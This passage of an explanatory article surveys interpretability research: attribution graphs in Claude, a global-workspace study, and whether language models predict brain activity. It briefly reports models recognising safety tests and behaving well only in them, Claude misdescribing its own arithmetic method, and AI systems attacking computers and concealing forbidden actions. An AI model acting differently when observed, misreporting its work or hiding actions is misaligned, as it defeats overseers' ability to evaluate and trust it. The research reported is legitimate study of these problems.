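| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total, if all count equally | 5 | −1.97 |

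Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and activations, then removed waves from its computation. Removing the five waves reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The explanation specifies every step, applies to all 12,769 possible sums and predicts the effect of an intervention, so it comes very close to a how-actually explanation.

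It also explains why this network grokked, or switched late from memorising to generalising. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the sums. It soon got those right, but it started to get the rest right only after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data. To see what had happened in between, they removed the five waves at different points in training. Early on, this made little difference to the sums the network had been trained on, so it must have memorised them. Later it did more and more damage, even while the network still did badly on new sums. The network was therefore developing the wave method long before its scores on new sums improved.

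*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that still drowned out the general method. But training also included weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller. The waves need less total weight than a long list of memorised sums, so weight decay gradually removed the list, and the scores on new sums then rose quickly.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some transformer designs solve the same task differently, by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Even small networks can be hard to interpret with confidence. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the analysis from modular addition to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a set of objects. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on reorderings and described a different algorithm. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues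 concluded that both descriptions were incomplete.

### Two routes to 95

Language models learn addition from text, and there is some evidence that they use similar waves. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that several medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and add by rotating the helix.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found several paths that run in parallel:

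- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates one for sums ending in 5.

The approximate sum and the last digit together determine the answer. For example, if "near 92" means from 88 to 97, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. The graph has no step in which the model carries a 1.

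The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such entries. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would be p(a) + q(b), one contribution from each number, and it would have to exceed a threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

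so if both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are not 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the separate numbers and their sum.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. This disrupted the last-digit path, but the size estimate still kept the answer in the nineties. Suppressing the size features disrupted the size estimate but not the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence about how they work in detail. The model seems to have reached 98 by adding 9 to itself, but then suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and it gave 91.

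The same table entry is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A memorised list of sums would not explain this. The model has a reusable part for adding digits, but researchers do not yet know how it recognises that a reference calls for addition.

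Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got the correct answer, 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method people describe in the text Claude learned from. But the graph for the question and answer contained the same parallel paths as before, so Claude's description of its method was wrong.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found something similar when they studied neurons in other models. They call it a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rough rules that together single out the answer. This may be compatible with Kantamneni and Tegmark's rotating helix, because a feature for numbers that end in 6 repeats every ten numbers, like a wave with a period of 10.

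### From Dallas to Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the attribution graph contains two routes to the answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The other is a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips the Texas step, perhaps because the two cities appeared together so often in the training data.

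Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Texas" hardly changes, and the model names something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California", taken from the Oakland prompt | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The swap is the most informative of these tests. If the direct route had determined the answer, the model should still have answered "Austin", since the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model also gave the capital of whichever state was swapped in, which a memorised link between two cities could not produce. Swapping in places that aren't US states worked too, but some needed a much stronger intervention, so the model's second step seems to work best for US states.

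These experiments push features beyond their normal range, a weakness they share with the experiment on the Golden Gate Bridge feature. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its usual value rather than to zero.

Other research supports the two-step account. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied the same task in a different model, without using learned features. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. The account also helps explain mistakes. In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues reported that models sometimes fail at two-step questions because they identify the middle term too late, after the layers that could have used it to find the second fact. Copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one often corrected the answer.

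Newer models seem to do more of this silent reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved tool for reading such intermediate steps from a model's activations. Researchers still need an intervention like the swap with California to show that the answer depends on the steps they read.

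### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise until the last word and only then choose a word that rhymes.

The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" several words before the end, since "like a" is a natural way to lead up to the word "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Suppressing it at any other token did not change the last word.

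They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70 per cent of cases the model ended the next line with the inserted word, usually in a line where the word made sense. With "green" inserted, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one poem, inserting "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", so the feature probably represents some of the animal's meaning as well as the word.

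This counts as a modest form of planning because the model represents a goal and an alternative in advance, and the goal shapes the words that lead up to it. The plan covers only one line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

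### How much of a model these methods reach

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so this doesn't mean anyone understands a quarter of what Claude does. Even for the successful prompts, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

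Part of the gap comes from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, then tested the result on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without great confidence. The top prediction stayed the same in half of the cases. Error nodes make the match exact for any single prompt, but they do this by adding back numbers that no one can interpret.

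The graphs also don't explain why information moves from one token to another. They show only what moves, because the method holds attention fixed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in French, an essential step worked by changing where attention heads attended, so the graph could not show it. The researchers cite this as a weakness of their method.

The amount of work is also a practical limit. Lindsey and colleagues write that a researcher can usually get the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours, and the researcher would then have 300 separate graphs to connect. Nobody has published a complete account of any frontier model, or even of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic,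 Google DeepMind and many other organisations, argues that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements.

### Why two teams changed their aims

Neel Nanda, the lead author of the modular addition study, went on to lead the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. On 1 December 2025 the team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that near-complete accounts of networks still felt far out of reach, although they could not rule out achieving them with more time and investment.

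Their main argument was that partial understanding was already useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Without needing a full account of the model, researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent.

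The DeepMind team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by approximation error, which is how far their reconstructions were from the original activations. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and no one could say what a lower but nonzero error meant for understanding. The team learned more when it tried to put the autoencoders to use. It had predicted that classifiers built on their features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The team now advocates "proxy tasks", which are tests with a clear result where success would count as progress towards a practical goal.

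Nanda has put the point more strongly elsewhere. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one researcher objected to the reasoning behind the change, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories and that choosing projects for their expected impact steers people away from fundamental discoveries.

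Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives these reasons, among others:

- Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol.
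- AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led a model to act as it did.

These are reasons to do something more urgent, and they would hold even if complete reverse engineering were possible. The DeepMind team's results are more relevant to whether it is possible, but they mostly concern one tool, the sparse autoencoder, which can fail as a classifier even if the model it was trained on has mechanisms people could understand.

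The newer methods describe what an activation represents, while attribution graphs trace how the model computes its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must have preserved much of its information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested without writing this in its output. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. Even an accurate description, such as "Texas", wouldn't show how the weights get from Dallas to Texas or from Texas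 to Austin.

Goodfire is still pursuing the older goal. Cammarata's findings about neurons have made him much more optimistic about understanding whole networks, and he proposes using AI agents to test explanations on a large scale.

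## A brain theory tested inside a language model

The researchers who traced addition and rhyme started from single prompts and followed the parts they found. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic started instead from a theory of how the human brain makes information available for thought. They asked what a language model would contain if something similar were true of it, then looked for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report finding it, at least in part.

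### Many processors and a small shared store

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, gives the example of a process that automatically turns the sound of a familiar language into recognisable speech. Recognising a face and keeping one's balance are also automatic.

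The workspace is a small store that all these processors share. Once information enters it, the brain broadcasts it widely, and the person can talk about it, keep it in mind or combine it with other thoughts. Someone who plans dinner while walking across the kitchen can list the ingredients, but she can't say which muscles kept her upright. This kind of access is distinct from felt experience, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

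The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the theory into one about neurons. Their commentary on the Anthropic study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes how information enters the store. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either spreads and sustains itself or dies away. They call the sudden spread ignition. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't, with little in between.

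Nobody had built such a store into ordinary language models. Chalmers (2023) wrote in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that a number of people had said these models did not seem to have one.

### How the Jacobian lens works

People can report what is in their workspace, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. The model may not be about to write those words, just as a person talking about something else can be ready to say "spider" if asked.

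Let h(t) be the residual stream at some layer and at token t. A small change to h(t) passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that token and at every later one. The rates at which the final numbers change with the earlier ones form a table called a Jacobian matrix. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

over 1,000 prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards. They then multiplied J by W, the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of WJ is a direction that belongs to one token, its J-lens vector. A small push in this direction makes the model readier to write that token, now or later, on average across many texts.

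The averaging is essential because it keeps a direction's effect on the model's general tendency to output "France" and removes effects that depend on the prompt. Suppose that a push in one direction changes the score for "France" by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in three prompts, while a push in another changes it by 3, −2 and −1. The averages are 1 and 0. The second direction has a large effect in each prompt, but the effects vary with the prompt and cancel out in the average.

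To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J, rescale it, apply W and list the tokens with the highest scores. (An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.) When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for its middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

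The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so one could build almost any activation by combining enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part is the nearest such sum to it. This part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance across activations.

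### Swapping Spanish for French

A word on the list could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish that didn't name the language, followed by a question or an instruction, and swapped the amounts of "Spanish" and "French" in the activations. An activation with 5 units along the "Spanish" vector and 1 along the "French" vector would get 1 and 5 instead, and everything else about it would stay the same.

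| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in this language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

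Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers about the language on nearly every trial but had almost no effect on the last two tasks. "Spanish" appeared on the lens's list about equally often in all the tasks, so a word's appearance on the list doesn't prove that the model is using it.

Eight passages is a small sample. The swap also covered only the tokens of the question, so Claude may have continued in Spanish by drawing on the passage itself. Another experiment avoided this problem by making the swap at every token. To break lines at a regular width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. When Claude simply continued a text with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the break.

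When Claude was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear in the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When Claude had to give the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. Results were similar across 11 passages. Claude must have had the count in every case, since it broke the lines correctly, but the count appeared in the J-space only when Claude had to report it or reason with it.

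### Reasoning with and without the J-space

Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The J-space part of a representation also had far more effect than its size would suggest. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude represented the unspoken middle step, this time without using the lens, and split each representation into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder, which made up roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the representation. When they held the J-space contents at their original values while swapping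 the remainder, the 28 per cent fell to 6, so most of the remainder's effect came from changing the J-space.

They then removed J-space content in bulk by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token in a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words Claude was likely to write next, because deleting those would merely have stopped Claude from writing them. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

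Claude still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed when it answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment or found answers in a passage. But its summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Claude also missed inferences from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and made plausible generic guesses instead. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced part of what the J-space does.

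### What the theory's own authors accept

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They have an interest in their theory's success, but their commentary also gives the most detailed list of ways Claude departs from it.

They accept that J-space contents are reportable, limited in number, available to many processes, and needed for deliberate reasoning but not for routine tasks. They also tentatively suggest that when Claude falsely said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying a 1, it resembled people who sincerely give wrong explanations of their own behaviour.

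The differences they discuss are large:

| | Human brain | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition | Information enters the workspace all at once or not at all | Some evidence of abrupt switching |
| Capacity | Three or four items, by most estimates of working memory | About 25 active tokens, but far fewer separate ideas |
| Dedicated cells | The theory predicts neurons with long-range fibres | Directions spread over ordinary units |
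| Recurrence | Loops sustain activity, even at rest | No loops within a pass |
| Body | A place in space, and signals of pleasure and pain | None |
| Lasting memory | Experiences leave long-term traces | A conversation doesn't change the weights |

Anthropic's team added a test of ignition after Dehaene and Naccache had drafted their objection. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two countries. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold. This resembles ignition, but it is weak evidence of a special gate into a workspace, because the jump also occurred in the activation as a whole, most of which lies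 outside the J-space.

The capacity figure can overstate the number of ideas in the J-space, because several active tokens can express one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. On recurrence, Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers may do some of what successive moments do in a brain, and that Claude forms a kind of loop when it reads its own output. They consider the lack of dedicated cells important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously.

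They also propose giving Claude the tests that neuroscientists use on people:

- In the local-global test, a sequence such as AAAAB breaks a local pattern but fits a larger one. People can predict from the local pattern even in sleep or coma, but they need to be conscious to follow the larger one.
- In trace conditioning, a person has to link two events across a gap. For Claude, the first word of a sequence could determine the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired Claude at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.
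- In an inclusion and exclusion test, Claude read about croissants and the Louvre and had either to name the country or to avoid naming it. Deleting the vector for the implied answer in the earlier workspace layers barely affected naming, but made Claude fail to avoid the word about five times as often.
- Tests of self-monitoring would check whether the J-space represents confidence and errors. Gurnee and colleagues have seen "damn" appear there after Claude failed to suppress a thought as instructed.

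The exclusion result is the most informative of these, because the theory links the workspace to overriding automatic responses, and the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that the J-space would do this.

### Replications and the charge of circularity

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda of its competitor Google DeepMind for a public review. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also reports an attempt with two junior researchers to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly released model. The results were mixed:

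| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model what to hold in mind | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda says the failures may be due to mistakes or to Qwen's weaker abilities. The result for two-step facts is harder to interpret. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping France for China could push the answer directly from Paris towards Beijing, with no second step. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation, but the Qwen experiment didn't rule it out. Nanda is still convinced that models have a kind of working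 memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace.

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel is much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Hoel (2026) argues that the lens measures how reportable something is, so it was bound to find something that resembles a workspace once the definition of a workspace had been reduced to little more than reportability. He is partly right, because Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their influence on later output, so it is not very surprising that many later parts of the model respond to them. But this choice did not guarantee that swapping "Spanish" would change the name of a currency without changing the language of the next sentence, since both are part of the output.

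Hoel's doubts about the layers are stronger. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors fall into three blocks of layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call sensory, workspace and motor. They admit they drew the boundary between workspace and motor layers partly after the fact, and say the transitions are more gradual in some models. Hoel cites an early outside analysis of open models that found no sharp division into three. Nanda's team found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. The three blocks may not be a general feature of language models.

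He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that a successful intervention may not show how part of a network uses a shared channel it depends on. That part might combine the message with its own knowledge, or it might only pass on an answer that another part had already worked out. Removing the channel ruins performance in both cases.

Their test uses two short stories. In the first, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football in the kitchen. They run the network on the first story, insert the internal message from the second, and ask where the football is. The answer will be "room" if the receiver ignores the message, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it combines "Bill" from the message with Bill's location in the first story.

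He and Wu built a small language model around a workspace, and 97 per cent of its answers were of the "hospital" kind. But of two other models that differed only in their training data, one combined information and the other passed it on, even though removing the channel had given the same result for both.

Either account could therefore explain why Claude reasoned less well after J-space content was removed. In a more informative experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in several prompts, and Claude gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. A single finished answer is unlikely to explain all three responses. However, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of some concepts may have failed because the lens has vectors only for single tokens.

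### The same organisation in different parts

If the likeness is real, the brain and Claude both have a small set of representations that many processes can use, among a much larger number that serve only particular tasks. The brain's workspace would depend on long-range neurons and loops of activity, while Claude's would depend on directions in a stream that runs once through a stack of layers. Functionalists have long argued, mostly with imagined examples, that different materials could share an organisation, and this would be an actual example.

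It would also count against explaining Claude's abilities by its neurons as such. The swap changes the currency but not the next sentence because the processes behind them use different representations, and the same explanation would apply to any system organised that way. Claude's units are much the same inside and outside the J-space. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it gave the output directions of single neurons no such advantage. Neurons still do the computing, but the difference comes from how training arranged them.

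The account is still only a mechanism sketch. Gurnee and colleagues found the shared store but no clear evidence of the separate, specialised processors that the theory places around it. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Nanda points out that the lens finds a model's variables but not its algorithms.

A theory of the brain may not have been needed to predict the J-space. Nanda had already expected something like it on engineering grounds, because circuits that exchange results benefit from a common format, just as parts of a program do. That would explain why Claude reuses the same vector for "France" in many tasks. The brain theory made a more specific prediction, that routine tasks would bypass the J-space, and the experiments with Spanish and with line breaks support it.

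Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and language models may have converged on a general solution to the problem of flexible thought. But these are only two cases, and they aren't independent, because Claude learned from text that people wrote. Finding the same division in a network never trained on human language would be much better evidence of convergence.

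## What it means that language models predict brain activity

In the workspace study, researchers looked inside Claude for something that a theory of the brain describes. Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison. Researchers give a person and a language model the same story, then use the model's activations to predict the person's brain activity. The predictions are much more accurate than chance, and in the early 2020s many researchers took this as evidence that language models process language much as brains do.

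### How an encoding model produces a brain score

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, and its blood oxygen rises a few seconds after they become more active. Other studies use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, or electrodes on the surface of the brain.

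An encoding model connects the language model to the recordings. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, describe its two parts: something that turns text into a list of numbers, and a linear map from those numbers to the brain's response. The procedure is usually as follows:

1. People read or hear sentences while a scanner records the response of each voxel.
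2. Researchers run the same sentences through a language model and save the activations of one layer.
3. For each voxel, they fit a set of weights that turns the activations into a predicted response. They use only some of the sentences for this, and the language model itself doesn't change.
4. They predict the voxel's responses to the remaining, held-out sentences.
5. They compare the predictions with the recordings, often by calculating a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

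Suppose the fitted map for one voxel is 0.5 times the first activation plus 1 times the second. With invented numbers, four held-out sentences might give:

| Held-out sentence | Activations | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| C | (2, 2) | 3 | 4 |
| D | (4, 2) | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.6. Part of the shortfall from 1 arises because a person's response varies each time they hear the same sentence. Lepori and colleagues used recordings of eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each. Researchers can use such repeats to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect model could reach on these recordings. If the ceiling is 0.75, dividing the correlation by it gives a corrected brain score of 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

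Many studies report squared correlations, which give the share of the variance a model explains. Here the model explains 0.36 of all the variance and 0.64 of the explainable variance, the part that isn't noise. A model that explains 100 per cent of the explainable variance may therefore explain only a small share of the total variance.

Real encoding models have far more weights than this one. GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 activations per token at each layer, while one widely used experiment recorded responses to only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a linear map can match any recordings exactly, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the map only on sentences that weren't used to fit it.

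### Why the early results suggested shared computation

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on how well they predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the explainable variance (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*). Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, and Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the brain might be optimised for the same task. Even untrained models scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design is somewhat brain-like.

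In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings from electrodes in the brains of people listening to a podcast. They proposed three principles that brains and language models share: both predict the next word before it arrives, both compute how unexpected it was once it arrives, and both represent words in a way that depends on context. The same year, Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King compared many networks with fMRI and MEG recordings and again found that networks that predicted words better tended to have higher brain scores. They described the convergence between the networks and the brain as partial.

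The reasoning from these results to a shared mechanism has three steps:

1. Language models' activations predict brain activity while people understand language.
2. The activity they predict reflects the processing of language, as opposed to some incidental feature of the experiment.
3. The predictions would not be this good unless the models computed in a similar way.

The first claim is well established, so the argument depends on the other two.

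### Sentence length, position and leaked data

Feghhi and colleagues re-examined Schrimpf's three datasets. They focused on one in which people read passages of three or four sentences and the researchers used one scan per sentence. Earlier studies had shuffled these sentences before splitting them into fitting and test sets.

Shuffling sentences before splitting them into training and test sets causes a problem because brain recordings change slowly. Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of one passage are 5.1, 5.3, 5.2 and 5.4, while its responses to the next passage are all close to 2. If the third sentence is in the test set and the other three are in the training set, averaging those three responses gives a good guess for the third, about 5.3, without using any of its words.

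To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that recorded only which passage a sentence belonged to and which sentences were next to it, and contained no language. With shuffled data, this predictor did better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 per cent in another. When they instead kept whole passages out of the fitting data, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

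The success of untrained models also had a simple explanation. Sentence length and position within the passage together predicted the brain responses as well as an untrained GPT2-XL did. After Feghhi and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, adding the model didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel. An untrained model can encode sentence length by accident. If its activations are slightly positive on average, say 0.1 per token, adding them up over a sentence gives about 0.8 for eight tokens and 1.5 for fifteen.

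The trained model did better than this, mostly because of static word vectors, which represent each word by the same numbers wherever it occurs. The senses of ambiguous words and the structure of sentences added a little more. So the trained model's score reflected language, though mainly the meanings of individual words.

The group's later analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, covered many more models on the same three datasets. Simple signals for word position and word rate were competitive with trained language models at predicting brain activity, and they fully accounted for the scores of untrained models.

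The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed a preprint of that analysis in his *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that the flaw undermined central results of the 2021 study but warned against extending the criticism to the whole field. Caucheteux and King and Goldstein's group had both kept neighbouring moments together when they divided their data. Caucheteux and King also found the link between word prediction and brain scores in much larger samples, about 100 people with fMRI and 95 with MEG, compared with 5 to 10 people per dataset in the 2021 study. Nastase has worked on some of the studies he defends, but anyone can check how a published study divided its data.

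He also pointed out that the 2021 datasets are unusual. Most used isolated sentences or short passages, which may give a language model little context. The researchers also chose voxels that respond strongly to all sentences, whereas an encoding model needs voxels that respond to some sentences more than others. So the flaw discredits particular results, but the better-designed studies still support the claim that models predict something about language.

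### Whether context and depth matter

A static vector for "bank" is the same in "river bank" and "bank loan", but a transformer gives the word different activations in the two phrases. If brain scores came from the way transformers compute, these contextual activations should predict brain activity clearly better than static vectors do. Successive layers might also match successive stages of processing in the brain, a pattern several earlier studies had reported.

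*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas on fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers. Each listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language for a little over an hour and a half. Yang and colleagues divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted each region's activity from static word vectors and from versions of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words using the words before and after them.

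BERT predicted activity in much the same widespread regions in all three languages. Contextual activations explained some variance that static ones didn't, but they didn't consistently predict activity better. The map of well-predicted regions barely changed from layer to layer, so depth in the model did not correspond to a sequence of stages in the brain. The comparison also included models that, like GPT-2, predict the next word.

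Yang and colleagues also looked at whether surprisal or intrinsic dimensionality could explain why some layers score higher than others. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, and it falls when a layer compresses information. Neither changed across the layers in the same way as the brain scores.

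They think the scores mainly reflect information about word meaning that persists from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a linear map can recover the same word information at almost any depth.

The method may have missed finer differences, though. Each scan took two seconds, long enough for several words, and averaging over a region hides differences between its voxels. Goldstein's electrodes recorded much faster changes. In that data, contextual activations predicted more sites than static vectors, though static vectors still predicted many. The results from *The Little Prince* are better evidence against inferring a brain hierarchy from a model's layers than against context having any role.

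There is also evidence that brain scores depend on more than word meaning. Damage to the left side of the brain is much more likely to impair language than damage to the right, yet early studies found that models predicted activity on both sides about equally well. According to *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations*, models come to predict the left side better as they gain formal linguistic competence, or command of a language's rules. We would not expect this if the predictions relied only on static word vectors.

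### A battery that no model passed

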